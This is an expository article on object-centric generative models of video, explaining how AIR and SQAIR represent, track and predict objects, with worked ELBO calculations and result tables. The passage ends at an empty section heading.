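# Object-centric generative models of video and their use as learned world simulators

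## What an object-centric generative model of video is

An object-centric generative model of video is a neural network that learns, from unlabeled video, to describe each frame as a set of separate objects. It carries each object's description from one frame to the next, predicts how the objects will move, and draws the predicted frames. This line of work began with *Attend, Infer, Repeat* (Eslami, Heess and colleagues, 2016), which presented AIR, a model of still images. *Sequential Attend, Infer, Repeat* (Kosiorek, Kim and colleagues, 2018) extended it to video as SQAIR. *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newest models, trained partly on real footage of robot arms.

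Kosiorek and colleagues trained SQAIR on clips of moving handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. A similar clip might have ten frames, each 50 by 50 pixels, in which a 3 and a 7 drift across a black background. Each frame has 2,500 brightness values, but nearly all of them follow from a few facts: how each digit is written, how large it is and where it sits.

A scene-centric model encodes the whole frame as one vector of, say, a hundred numbers. If the frame shows a 3 and a 7, no part of the vector is reserved for either digit, so moving the 3 slightly to the left may change all hundred numbers. An object-centric model keeps a separate group of variables, called an object latent, for each object. In AIR and SQAIR, each group consists of a "what" variable for appearance, a "where" variable for position and size, and a presence variable that records whether the object exists. Moving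 the 3 means changing its "where" variable, and deleting it means setting its presence variable to zero, while the 7's variables stay the same. One network draws both digits, so what it learns about the shape of a 3 in one corner of the frame also applies in the other corners.

Many large video models are scene-centric in a different way. They cut each frame into a regular grid of patches. Daniel and colleagues compare this with how language models split text into words or pieces of words. The patch boundaries don't depend on where the objects are, so one patch may hold half of the 3 and a corner of the 7.

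Eslami and colleagues explained why a model should separate objects with the example of a robot clearing a table after dinner, which must work out which things are on the table, what kind they are and where each one lies. They trained their model to draw images, but they cared more about how well it described scenes. Kosiorek and colleagues added that people expect objects not to suddenly appear or vanish, and that a model with this expectation built into its structure should need far less supervision.

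### Latent variables, encoder and decoder

A latent variable is a variable in a model that is not observed in the data. The clip of the two digits, for example, contains pixels but no record of where the digits are. A latent-variable model describes how a frame could have been generated. It first samples latents, written z, from a distribution called the prior, p(z). A neural network called the decoder then maps z to a distribution over frames, p(x|z), where x is the frame.

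Recognising the objects in a given frame means running this account backwards. Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

The left-hand side is the true posterior, the distribution over latents given the frame. Computing it requires p(x), which is a sum over every possible setting of the latents. Those settings include every pair of shapes in every pair of places and, when the number of objects is unknown, every number of objects. No practical method computes this sum exactly.

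Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, offered a way round this problem with the variational autoencoder, which nearly all the models in this line build on. They trained a second network, the encoder, to compute an approximate posterior q(z|x) directly from the frame. The encoder typically returns a mean and a spread for each latent variable. The same encoder works for every image, so there is no need for a new search each time.

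Encoder and decoder train together on one objective, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

log p(x) ≥ E_q( log p(x|z) ) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term on the right rewards reconstruction. It is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the actual frame, given latents drawn from the encoder's distribution. The second term penalizes the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, show that the gap between the two sides of the inequality equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. Raising the bound therefore tends to improve the model's fit to the data and bring the encoder's distribution closer to the true posterior.

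A small calculation shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose a single number gives the horizontal position of the 3, and its prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a given frame, the encoder returns a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The penalty for this variable is then about 1.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). An encoder that returned the prior for every frame would have no penalty, but the decoder would then draw the 3 in the wrong place and the reconstruction term would drop. Encoding the position therefore improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than the penalty.

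### From one image to a clip

One could apply an image model to each of the ten frames separately. Every frame would then pay the full 1.9 nats for the position of the 3, although anyone who had watched the first four frames could say roughly where it would be in the fifth. Video models replace the fixed prior with one that depends on the past. Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, did this without objects: the prior at each step depended on the hidden state of a recurrent network, which is a running summary of the sequence so far. Denton and Fergus (2018), in *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior*, derived the bound for video and showed how the penalty splits into one term per time step. For a ten-frame clip whose frames depend on the past only through the latents, the objective is a sum over t from 1 to 10:

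log p(x₁ … x₁₀) ≥ Σₜ { E_q( log p(xₜ|zₜ) ) − KL( q(zₜ|x₁ … xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|z₁ … zₜ₋₁) ) }

Here the penalty and the reconstruction term are both averages over latents drawn from the encoder. Models differ in how much of the past the encoder uses. The first frame has no past, so it needs its own prior, which Daniel and colleagues set by hand.

The network that computes the prior for the next frame is the dynamics module. In the example, suppose it predicts that the 3 will be at 0.48 with a spread of 0.1, and the encoder then places it at 0.5 with the same spread. The penalty falls from 1.9 nats to 0.02. Now suppose the two object latents swap between frames, so that the latent that described the 3 now describes the 7, at −0.5 on the other side of the picture. The penalty for that single variable rises to about 48 nats. Real models also learn the spread, and a wider spread reduces the penalty, but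 a swap still increases it. The objective therefore favours motion that the dynamics module can predict and latents that stay on the same object.

The dynamics module also shapes the latents, because training everything together pushes the encoder to describe objects in terms that the module can forecast. SQAIR's decoder renders each frame from the current latents alone, so anything that persists in the picture, such as the slant of the 7, must persist in the latents. The frame predictor in Denton and Fergus's model also takes in earlier frames directly, so it can carry such details forward without keeping them in the latents.

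### Reconstructing, predicting and sampling

Once trained, such a model can produce video in three ways, which test different parts of it.

In reconstruction, the encoder receives every frame and the decoder redraws it. The redrawn frames can be excellent even if the dynamics module is poor, because the encoder corrects the latents using each real frame.

In conditional prediction, the encoder receives only the opening frames. The dynamics module then predicts the latents for each later frame, the decoder turns them into an image, and the next prediction is based on them. This loop is called a rollout, and errors can build up in it. Rollout lengths vary widely. Kosiorek and colleagues gave SQAIR three frames of a digit clip and had it continue from there. Daniel and colleagues gave their model six frames from a set of robot videos called Sketchy and had it predict the next 44, after training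 it on sequences of only 20 frames.

In unconditional sampling, the model generates a video without any conditioning input. It samples even the first frame's latents from the prior, so the prior on its own must produce believable object counts, shapes and movements.

Reconstructions are evidence that the encoder captured meaningful content in the video and that the decoder can render it. A claim about simulation should be judged by the model's rollouts. Papers often report reconstructions alone, and readers can easily mistake them for evidence about prediction.

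Rollouts are also hard to score when more than one future is possible. If the 3 may bounce either left or right, a prediction of "left" can be sensible and still differ from the recorded clip in every pixel that matters. A model that can give only one answer tends to produce a blurred average of both. Researchers who model uncertain futures therefore often draw many samples and compare their overall statistics with those of real videos, most commonly using the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), where lower is better.

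Some models infer a latent action, a variable for whatever changed between two frames that the past did not determine. Latent actions inferred from a real clip carry some information about its future into the prediction, so scores obtained with them measure something between reconstruction and true forecasting. Daniel and colleagues report frame-by-frame similarity for prediction conditioned on latent actions, and FVD for videos in which the model samples the latent actions itself.

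### Generative models, world models and world simulators

"Generative" here means that the model draws frames. This excludes a large and successful family of models that predict only latents. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network predicts the encoded form of the future and never turns it back into pixels. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, the most prominent advocate of this approach, argues that drawing every pixel wastes capacity on lighting and texture. Skipping the pixels can also save time. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a JEPA-type robot planner that needs about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for planning by generating pixels. The drawback is that people cannot look at the prediction, and software cannot read it without a learned component of its own. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*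 (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory makes a more modest case for drawing frames, arguing that reconstruction quality is a good way to trace what a compressed description has lost. Some object-centric models also predict only latents, and although they are candidates for the same uses, they are not generative in this sense.

The term "world model" has no agreed definition, but its core meaning is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often given an agent's actions. The Shanghai team would reserve the name for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how it changes over time (and under intervention, where relevant), and make testable predictions. SQAIR is a world model only in a limited sense, because it can continue a clip but has no input for an intervention such as pushing the 3 to the left. Kosiorek and colleagues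 mentioned its use as a world model only as a future possibility, mainly for games with simple backgrounds.

A world simulator must also let someone run it forward under chosen actions or changes, and it must be able to stand in for the real environment. Wang and colleagues formally distinguish a world model from a rigorous simulator. Their world model takes a state and an action and returns a distribution over next states. Their rigorous simulator also returns structured feedback, including the agent's position, sensor readings, task signals such as reward, and data on the entities and physical quantities in the scene. Its evolution must be physically consistent in a way users can verify, free of drift, and statistically reproducible. It must also support closed-loop testing, in which an agent's actions and the simulator's responses feed into each other.

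Other writers use "simulator" far more loosely. The survey *World Models* (2026) proposes "generative world simulators" as a name for systems that produce realistic sensory data without necessarily allowing control, which is close to the reverse of Wang and colleagues' usage. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) calls such a system a renderer. It defines a renderer as outputting what a viewer would see, and a simulator as outputting the state of the world, meaning the objects with their positions, velocities and properties. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which introduced the video generator Sora, described a patch-based model with no built-in representation of objects and presented it as a step towards general-purpose simulators. It also listed failures that matter more in a simulator than in a film, including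 glass that did not shatter properly and objects that appeared from nowhere.

The strict sense is the useful one for judging object-centric models, because a list of objects with positions and appearances already somewhat resembles a state. We need evidence to tell whether the resemblance is good enough to build on.

### What to ask of any such model

The ELBO does not define what counts as an object. Given the architecture, training settles on whatever division makes the frame compact to encode and easy to reconstruct. For two digits well apart on a black background, this division is likely to match the one a person would make. When the digits overlap, the model may use a single latent to represent both as one oddly shaped object. In real footage, it is unclear even to people whether a pedestrian and a suitcase are one object or two. It helps to know who or what sets the number of objects,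 and whether anyone has compared the model's divisions with human ones.

The numbering of objects is arbitrary, so swapping the complete latents of a 3 and a 7 makes the decoder of AIR or SQAIR draw exactly the same frame. A model can therefore reconstruct a video perfectly even if its object labels swap at every step. Only something outside the decoder, such as the prior from the previous frame, can keep each latent assigned to the same object. This is hard when digits cross or when they leave the frame and return, as they do in SQAIR's training clips.

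A dynamics module predicts the future, either by treating each object alone or by letting objects influence one another. Modeling these interactions is necessary for billiard balls, which collide, but not for digits that pass straight through each other. The module may predict one future or many, may or may not accept actions as input, and may be unable to add objects that were absent from the opening frames. A model can reconstruct every frame of a billiards game and still be unable to usefully predict what happens after the next shot.

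## How Attend, Infer, Repeat splits an image into objects

Attend, Infer, Repeat (AIR) shows, in the simple setting of still images, how a network trained only to redraw pictures can learn to divide them into objects. The division arises mostly because AIR describes an image one rectangular patch at a time and its training objective penalizes each extra patch. Adding a patch therefore raises the objective only if it improves the drawing by more than the penalty.

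### A recipe for an image

Eslami and colleagues start from an account of how an image could arise. For pictures of digits, the recipe has five steps:

1. Draw the number of objects, n, from a prior that favours small numbers.
2. For each object, draw a "where" variable of three numbers (size, horizontal position and vertical position) and a "what" variable of 50 numbers, all from Gaussian distributions.
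3. Pass each "what" variable through the decoder, which returns a patch of 28 by 28 pixels.
4. Resize and shift each patch according to its "where" variable, and add all the patches together on a black canvas of 50 by 50 pixels.
5. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every pixel.

If z stands for the latents of all n objects, the probability of an image is

p(x) = Σₙ p(n) ∫ p(z|n) p(x|z) dz

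The generative model in Attend, Infer, Repeat is harder to invert than an ordinary variational autoencoder's because the number of latents differs from image to image, and because swapping the latents of two objects gives an equally good explanation of the same image.

AIR handles a varying number of objects by encoding the count n as a string of binary presence variables, n ones followed by a zero, so two objects give 1, 1, 0. Any prior over counts determines the probabilities of these variables. If object i − 1 exists, object i exists with probability P(at least i objects) / P(at least i − 1 objects). For example, if zero, one and two objects are equally likely, the successive probabilities of a 1 are 2/3, 1/2 and 0. The code for two objects then has probability 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3, where the last factor is the probability of the final 0. For digits, Eslami and colleagues used a geometric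 prior, which makes the probability of a 1 the same number ρ at every step, so each additional object multiplies the prior probability by ρ.

### One object at a time

The encoder in Attend, Infer, Repeat (AIR) is a recurrent network that runs once per object. If an image contains a 3 and a 7, the network's first pass takes in the whole image and outputs the probability that there is an object to describe, along with a mean and a spread for that object's position and size. AIR samples a presence variable and a "where" variable from these distributions. If presence is 1, it crops the window that "where" specifies, here the one around the 3. This crop is usually called a glimpse.

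A module called a spatial transformer crops the glimpse from the image. Suppose image coordinates run from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and a window has centre 0.5 and scale 0.4. A point at coordinate u in the glimpse then takes its brightness from the point 0.4u + 0.5 in the image, so the glimpse covers the stretch from 0.1 to 0.9. Most of these image points fall between pixels, so the transformer interpolates between neighbouring pixels. The glimpse therefore changes smoothly as the window moves or grows, which makes it possible to calculate, during training, which small shift of the window would improve the drawing.

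A second, smaller encoder turns the glimpse into a mean and a spread for the "what" variable. The decoder draws a patch from a sample of that variable, and the spatial transformer uses the inverse mapping to paste the patch onto the canvas where the glimpse was taken. Then the recurrent network runs again with an updated hidden state. On the second pass it should describe the 7, and on the third it should return a presence of 0, which ends the process. *Attend Infer Repeat*, a tutorial for the probabilistic programming language Pyro, explains that it is faster to run the same number of steps for every image and ignore whatever follows the first 0, because a computer can then process many images together.

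Written out, the encoder's distribution is

q(z, n|x) = { Πᵢ q(zⁱ, presⁱ = 1 | x, z¹ … zⁱ⁻¹) } × q(presⁿ⁺¹ = 0 | x, z¹ … zⁿ)

where the product runs over the n objects. Every factor depends on the objects already described. Without that dependence, nothing would stop the network from describing the 3 twice and leaving out the 7.

### What a second digit costs

A second object is worthwhile if it raises the ELBO. For a rough calculation, suppose the 7 consists of 80 fully bright pixels. With a noise level of 0.3, leaving one bright pixel black lowers the log-likelihood by 1 / (2 × 0.3²), or about 5.6 nats, so leaving out the whole digit lowers it by about 444. If the decoder draws the digit with an error of 0.3 at each of those pixels, the loss is only 40 nats. Drawing the 7 therefore raises the log-likelihood by about 404 nats.

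This gain must outweigh the KL penalty for one more object latent, which includes −ln ρ for its presence variable. Adam Kosiorek, the first author of SQAIR, asked about the value of ρ while reimplementing AIR. He reports in *Implementing Attend, Infer, Repeat* that it fell from nearly 1 to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰, depending on the dataset, over the first 100,000 training iterations. At 10⁻⁵, each object's presence variable adds about 12 nats to the penalty. Three numbers for position and size, at 1.9 nats each, add about 6. If the appearance code adds 30, the second object increases the penalty by 48 nats, far less than the 404 it gains.

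The table extends the example to other explanations of the image. All figures are in nats, and the best explanation has the lowest total.

| Explanation | Drawing error | Presence | Position and size | Appearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for the 3, none for the 7 | 484 | 12 | 6 | 30 | 532 |
| One latent for each digit | 80 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 176 |
| One for each digit, and a third for a faint stroke | 60 | 36 | 18 | 68 | 182 |
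| One latent for both digits, if they touch | 85 | 12 | 6 | 63 | 166 |

The third latent corrects a stroke of the 7 that the decoder drew too faintly. This improves the reconstruction by 20 nats, but the latent's position and simple shape subtract 14 and the penalty for its presence subtracts another 12, so adding it lowers the objective by 6 nats. Without the presence penalty, adding it would raise the objective, and training could favor building each digit out of several pieces.

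With a value of 10⁻⁵, the prior describes the data poorly. A model that sampled its object counts from it would almost always produce a blank canvas, yet a third of the images in the digit dataset contain two digits. *Implementing Attend, Infer, Repeat* explains that the value is so small for a practical reason. The drawing error is summed over every pixel in the image, and it would outweigh a mild preference for few objects. The researcher who sets ρ therefore has some influence over how finely AIR divides an image.

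The last row of the table shows how two digits can become one object. When they touch, a single window only slightly larger than a digit covers both. Its appearance code must describe two shapes and how they fit together, which takes 63 nats in the example, but the model no longer needs to encode a second object's presence and position. The decoder stretches its patch over a larger area, so the drawing is a little blurrier. In the example, the blur adds 5 nats and merging saves 15. If the digits were at opposite ends of the image, one window would have to span the whole image, and the blur would add far more nats than merging saves. The decoder must also have learned to draw such compound shapes, which is more likely if they are common in the training data.

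Kosiorek's explanation of what AIR treats as an object fits this arithmetic. Pixels within an object are good predictors of one another and poor predictors of the pixels outside it, so one code per object is usually the shortest description. But by the same standard, two things that always appeared side by side would count as one object. Kosiorek and colleagues found that AIR often merges objects that are close together, and pointed out that it can't use motion to tell them apart because it sees only a single image.

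### Learning a yes-or-no decision

Training requires computing how a small change in the encoder's outputs would change the ELBO. This is straightforward for position, size and appearance, which AIR samples using the reparameterisation trick. For example, it samples a position as mean + spread × ξ, where ξ is random noise from a fixed distribution. Once ξ has a value, the position is an ordinary function of the mean and the spread, so the gradient can pass through it.

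The reparameterization trick fails for presence, which is either 0 or 1, because a slight rise in the probability usually leaves the sample unchanged and occasionally flips it. AIR instead uses a likelihood-ratio estimator, which samples the variable, computes the objective, and multiplies it by the gradient of the sample's log-probability. This estimator is right on average, but single estimates can be far from the true gradient.

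Let p be the encoder's probability that the 7 exists. Using the totals in the table, the objective is −176 if the sample is 1 and −532 if it is 0 (ignoring constants and a small term for the encoder's own uncertainty), so the average objective rises at a rate of 356 as p increases. At p = 0.5, the estimator returns 2 × (−176) = −352 when the sample is 1, and −2 × (−532) = 1,064 when it is 0. These average to the correct value of 356, but half the time the estimate is negative, which lowers p just after the encoder has correctly included the 7.

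Subtracting a baseline from the objective reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. The baseline is a guess at the objective made without knowing the sample. If it is −354, both outcomes give a gradient estimate of exactly 356. The average stays unbiased because the multipliers 2 and −2 cancel. Real images differ in how hard they are to draw, so AIR trains another network to predict the baseline from the image and the latents sampled so far. In Kosiorek's reimplementation, gradients from ordinary backpropagation had a variance of around 0.01. The likelihood-ratio gradients had a variance of around 1,000, which the baseline reduced to about 0.1.

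Training was still fragile. Only about one in five of Kosiorek's runs matched the published performance, and most of the others ended up using either no objects or as many as possible. Kosiorek suspected the code more than the model. But Kosiorek and colleagues later tried the same kind of estimator for SQAIR, found it sensitive to its settings, and chose another. The Pyro tutorial describes one way a run can fail. An untrained decoder draws every object as a grey square, which makes the image worse, so the encoder learns to switch objects off before the decoder has learned to draw any. Starting with a decoder that draws almost nothing avoids this.

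### Counting digits without labels

Eslami and colleagues trained AIR on 60,000 images of 50 by 50 pixels, each with zero, one or two MNIST digits that did not overlap. It received no labels and could use up to three objects per image. Early in training, it used all three steps and reconstructed the images poorly. It then learned to reconstruct them well while still using all three steps, and learned to stop early only near the end of training. The trained model found the digits, counted them accurately and never used its third step. The Pyro tutorial, which uses a milder and fixed ρ of 0.01, reports a count accuracy of 98.7% on its training images, close to the original result. AIR processed the digits in an order that depended on their positions and differed between training runs, because the objective does not favour any particular order.

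The latents were also useful for other tasks. A classifier trained on AIR's latents learned to add the two digits in an image, or to tell whether they were in ascending order, from a fraction of the labelled examples that a convolutional network trained on pixels needed.

When trained on images with at most two digits, AIR almost never counted the digits correctly in images with three. Eslami and colleagues attributed this to the recurrent network, which had learned that a third digit never appears. Their variant, difference-AIR or DAIR, prevents the recurrent network from learning such patterns. After each object, DAIR subtracts the image from the canvas drawn so far and passes the difference to a feed-forward network, which describes the next object. Once DAIR has drawn two of three digits, the remainder looks much like the single-digit images it was trained on. DAIR counted three digits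 much better than AIR did, though it still made mistakes.

Eslami and colleagues compared AIR and DAIR with DRAW (Deep Recurrent Attentive Writer), which also builds an image in steps. DRAW used 40 steps, none of which corresponds to an object. They scored the models by free energy, the negative of the ELBO, where lower is better. On images with up to two digits, DRAW scored −637, AIR −620 and DAIR −611. On images with three digits, DAIR scored −424, DRAW −406 and AIR −316. DRAW had learned to leave out exactly one of the three digits. DRAW scored best on familiar digit counts without representing objects, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model has found the objects. AIR's poor score on three digits shows that separate object latents do not guarantee generalisation to new counts, because the network that infers them must also generalise.

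On Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, AIR could use up to four objects per character. It divided the characters into pieces resembling pen strokes, although it was given no information about how people had drawn them. Strokes recur across characters and take little information to encode, so nothing in AIR favored treating each character as one object, as a reader probably would.

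### When the renderer is known

In another set of experiments, Eslami and colleagues replaced the learned decoder with the graphics engine of MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The shapes were already known, so AIR only had to learn to infer which ones were present, along with their positions and angles. The "what" variable became a choice among three object types. Like presence, this variable is discrete, so training it requires the likelihood-ratio estimator. The engine doesn't supply gradients for position and angle, so the researchers estimated them by changing each value slightly, rendering the scene again and measuring the difference.

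With a single cube, sphere or cylinder on a table, AIR reliably recovered the object's type and pose. An identical network trained on labeled examples had trouble with the cube. A cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so several angles are equally right, but training on labels treats only one of them as correct. AIR is trained to reproduce the picture, so any angle that does so is a correct answer.

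In the next experiment, the table holds up to three items of crockery. When the same item could appear more than once, the supervised network did poorly because its labels imposed an arbitrary order on identical objects. AIR had a much lower reconstruction error and counted the objects far more accurately. When each item could appear only once, the supervised network was easier to train and AIR's advantage mostly disappeared. The experiment is good evidence for AIR's method of inference, but it doesn't test whether AIR could have learned what a cup looks like.

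### Where the design runs out

AIR's prior treats objects as independent, so it cannot represent that cups stand beside plates or that two solid objects never occupy the same space. Its learned decoder adds patches together, so the canvas becomes twice as bright as white where two white digits cross, and no variable records which object is in front. Eslami and colleagues showed AIR correctly counting overlapping coloured shapes, even two of the same kind, but they had produced those images by adding the shapes together, as the decoder does.

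The canvas starts out black and AIR has no latent for the background, so a textured wall would count as reconstruction error unless AIR used some of its objects to draw it. The windows are rectangular, so a window around one object also includes anything else inside it, which the encoder has to learn to ignore. Kosiorek and colleagues found that AIR also performs poorly on digits partly cut off by the edge of the image. Later models change how objects combine into a picture by adding masks, depth and backgrounds.

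The amount of computation is a separate obstacle. Crawford and Pineau (2019) point out in *Spatially Invariant Unsupervised Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* that AIR pastes every object onto a full-sized canvas, so the computation grows with the number of pixels times the number of objects. Doubling the width and height of an image at the same density of objects makes drawing take 16 times as much computation. Learning also gets harder, because the recurrent network must learn by trial and error to assign a different object to each step.

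Crawford and Pineau's model, SPAIR, lays a grid over the image and lets each cell propose one object, positioned relative to that cell. A convolutional network applies the same computation to every part of the image. SPAIR adds a depth variable and transparency to each object. During training it also lets presence take values between 0 and 1, so it can use the reparameterisation trick instead of the noisy estimator. Crawford and Pineau compared SPAIR with AIR on images with one to nine small digits. Although they told AIR how many digits there were, SPAIR located them far more accurately when there were many. It also coped with larger images than it had trained on, and its accuracy fell only gradually as the number of digits rose to 20. To avoid detecting one object twice, SPAIR processes its cells in order, with each cell taking account of nearby objects already found. *SPACE* (2020) made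 this step parallel and noted that SPAIR's grid sets a maximum number of objects it can detect.

*Faster Attend-Infer-Repeat with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2019) introduced SuPAIR, which keeps AIR's recurrent search but replaces the neural decoder with sum-product networks. These build a complicated distribution from weighted sums and products of simple ones, in a way that allows exact calculation. As Kossen, Stelzner and colleagues (2019) explain in *Structured Object-Aware Physics Prediction for Video Modeling and Planning*, SuPAIR can therefore compute the probability of an image from the objects' positions and sizes alone, averaging over every possible appearance. Because there is less to infer, the gradients are less noisy, and SuPAIR learns about ten times as fast as AIR. It also handles occlusion consistently and models background noise. However, it drops the "what" variable.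 Kossen and colleagues built a video model on SuPAIR and matched objects between frames by position.

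## Carrying objects from one frame to the next

AIR cannot link the 3 in one frame to the 3 in the next. When it is run on each frame of a clip, it lists the digits afresh in an order that depends on their positions, so its first latent may describe the 3 in one frame and the 7 in the next. SQAIR describes each object as AIR does, but adds rules for carrying these descriptions from one frame to the next. In each frame, it first updates or drops its existing object latents (propagation), then adds latents for objects it has not yet described (discovery).

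### The joint distribution

Write zₜᴾ for the latents that survive from frame t − 1, zₜᴰ for the newly introduced ones, and zₜ for both groups together. For a ten-frame clip, Kosiorek and colleagues define the model as

p(x₁ … x₁₀, z₁ … z₁₀) = p(z₁ᴰ) p(x₁|z₁) × Πₜ { p(zₜᴾ|zₜ₋₁) × p(zₜᴰ|zₜᴾ) × p(xₜ|zₜ) }

where the product runs from the second frame to the tenth. Inside the braces stand the propagation prior, the discovery prior and the decoder, which is AIR's.

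SQAIR's propagation prior draws a new presence variable for each latent in the previous frame. If that variable is 1, the prior also draws a new "what" and "where" from Gaussians whose means and spreads come from a recurrent network's summary of the past. Presence can be 1 only if it was 1 in the previous frame, so a latent that SQAIR has dropped never comes back.

The discovery prior draws the number of new objects from a learned distribution. This number ranges from zero to a fixed maximum minus the number of objects already propagated. The position and appearance of a new object come from fixed Gaussians, as in AIR.

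With these priors, keeping an object adds far fewer nats than introducing one. In the earlier example, a new digit added 36 nats for position, size and appearance, but it might add only 1 or 2 in each later frame once the propagation prior can predict it.

### The order of operations in a frame

SQAIR's encoder contains three recurrent networks. The discovery network works like AIR's. The temporal network carries a separate hidden state for each object through time. The relation network runs across the objects within one frame, so each update can take earlier ones into account. *R-SQAIR* (Stanić and Schmidhuber, 2019) later added a module that compares all pairs of objects in parallel.

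Propagation handles the existing latents one after another. For the latent that describes the 3, it goes through these steps:

1. A small network predicts where the 3 should be now, from its last position and its temporal state.
2. The spatial transformer crops a glimpse at the predicted location, and a glimpse encoder turns it into a code.
3. The relation network combines this code with the 3's previous latents, its temporal state, and the updated latents of the object handled just before.
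4. SQAIR samples a new "where" variable.
5. The spatial transformer crops a second glimpse at that position.
6. The temporal network updates the 3's hidden state using the second glimpse.
7. SQAIR samples a new "what" variable and then a new presence variable.

Discovery begins after every old latent has been through this loop. It takes in the whole frame and a summary of the propagated latents, which is meant to keep it from describing the 3 again. SQAIR computes the summary by encoding each latent separately and adding the results, so the order of the latents doesn't matter. Discovery then proposes objects one by one until it samples a presence of 0. Every latent with a presence of 1 goes on to the next frame.

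Suppose the first frame shows a 3 and a 7, the 7 drifts out of view before the second frame, and a 5 enters in the third. If inference works correctly, the presence variables take these values:

| Frame | Latent 1 (the 3) | Latent 2 (the 7) | Latent 3 (the 5) | Presence values sampled in discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, discovered | 1, discovered | none yet | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, propagated | 0, dropped | none yet | 0 |
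| 3 | 1, propagated | gone | 1, discovered | 1, 0 |

If the 7 came back in a fourth frame, SQAIR's discovery step would have to represent it with a fourth latent. SQAIR would draw the returning digit correctly, but its latents would not record that it is the same 7 as before.

### Identity swaps

SQAIR did not track objects properly without the crop at the predicted location. In an early version, Kosiorek and colleagues gave the relation network a code for the entire frame, so propagation had as much access to the image as discovery did. The trained model often did not use the latents from the previous frame. It inferred the digits from scratch, sometimes in a different order, and the latent for the 3 was then assigned to the 7. The objective penalizes such swaps, but evidently not enough to prevent them. Swaps also occurred when the researchers replaced the full code with a low-resolution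 image or a much shorter code.

With the crop, the network that updates the 3 receives a sharp view of only the area where the 3 should be, so it has no information about a 7 on the other side of the picture. Kosiorek and colleagues report that this solved the problem, though they illustrate the swaps with example clips and give no rate for them. The crop depends on a good prediction of the motion. It should help least when two digits cross, because both are then inside the crop and the network can tell them apart only by using the 3's history.

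### Training on five explanations at once

The ordinary ELBO scores one sampled explanation at a time, so a single bad sample can lower it drastically. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, proposed drawing K samples and averaging their weights before taking the logarithm:

L_K = E( log { (1/K) Σₖ wₖ } ), with wₖ = p(x, zₖ) / q(zₖ|x)

For SQAIR, x is a whole clip and each zₖ is a complete explanation of that clip. With K = 1, the bound is the usual ELBO. Burda and colleagues proved that adding samples never loosens the bound, and that under a mild condition it approaches log p(x) as K grows. They argued that an encoder may be good enough for accurate inference even if only a fifth of its samples are good explanations.

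For example, in the previous section's image of a 3 and a 7, an explanation with both digits scored −176, and one without the 7 scored −532. If the encoder includes the 7 half the time, the one-sample bound averages −354. With five samples, the bound averages about −188, because all five leave out the 7 only one time in 32.

Presence is still a yes-or-no variable, so its gradient is still noisy. Mnih and Rezende (2016), in *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, pointed out that the simplest estimator for this bound multiplies the gradient of every sample by the same number. If only one of the five samples includes the 7, that number is about −178 for all of them, so the good sample gets no more credit than the bad ones. Their estimator, VIMCO, computes a separate signal for each sample by taking the log of the average weight and subtracting what that log would be if the sample's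 weight equalled the geometric mean of the others. The signal is then about +354 for the sample with the 7 and close to zero for the other four. When four of the five include the 7, the signals shrink to +0.29 for each of those and −0.22 for the fifth. Because the other samples serve as the baseline, VIMCO does not need the baseline network that AIR trains.

Kosiorek and colleagues trained SQAIR with K = 5 and VIMCO, using the reparameterization trick for position and appearance. They started with three-frame clips and added one frame every 100,000 training steps until the clips were ten frames long.

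### Moving digits

The main test used 60,000 training clips and 10,000 test clips with zero, one or two digits. The digits never overlapped in the first frame, and any that left the picture came back. The baselines were AIR, applied to each frame separately, and the variational recurrent neural network (VRNN) of Chung and colleagues, which describes each frame with one unstructured vector. "Conv" marks models with convolutional encoders and decoders, and "MLP" marks fully connected ones. The log-likelihoods are positive because they come from densities over continuous pixel values.

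| Measure | MLP AIR | MLP VRNN | Conv VRNN | MLP SQAIR | Conv SQAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 6443.6 | 5959.3 | 6561.9 | 6617.6 | 6784.8 |
| Reconstruction | 6830.6 | 6108.7 | 6737.8 | 6786.5 | 6923.8 |
| KL penalty | 352.6 | 218.3 | 270.2 | 164.5 | 134.6 |
| Counting accuracy | 0.9058 | n/a | n/a | 0.9986 | 0.9974 |
| Addition accuracy | 0.8644 | 0.8059 | 0.8536 | 0.9998 | 0.9990 |

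Convolutional SQAIR beat the convolutional VRNN by 223 nats per clip, with the same number of parameters and a matched limit on the number of latents. AIR reconstructed the frames slightly better than the fully connected SQAIR, but its KL penalty was more than twice as high because it encodes every digit from scratch in every frame. AIR also miscounted more often because it merged overlapping digits, which SQAIR could keep apart by using the frames before they overlapped. In the addition test, a classifier had to compute the sum of the digits from the latents of a single frame, and SQAIR's latents again worked best.

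None of these scores shows whether a latent stays on the same digit, because a model that swapped the 3 and the 7 could still count and add correctly. Kosiorek and colleagues also tried a harder version of the data, in which digits appeared and vanished at arbitrary times. They show an example in which SQAIR picks up a new digit midway and rediscovers one that had vanished, but they give no score.

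The SQAIR paper reports several failures. In some training runs, SQAIR discovered every object again in the second frame and began to track only in the third. It occasionally rediscovered a digit after a heavy overlap. In other runs, it relied on discovery alone and found every object anew in each frame.

### Pedestrians

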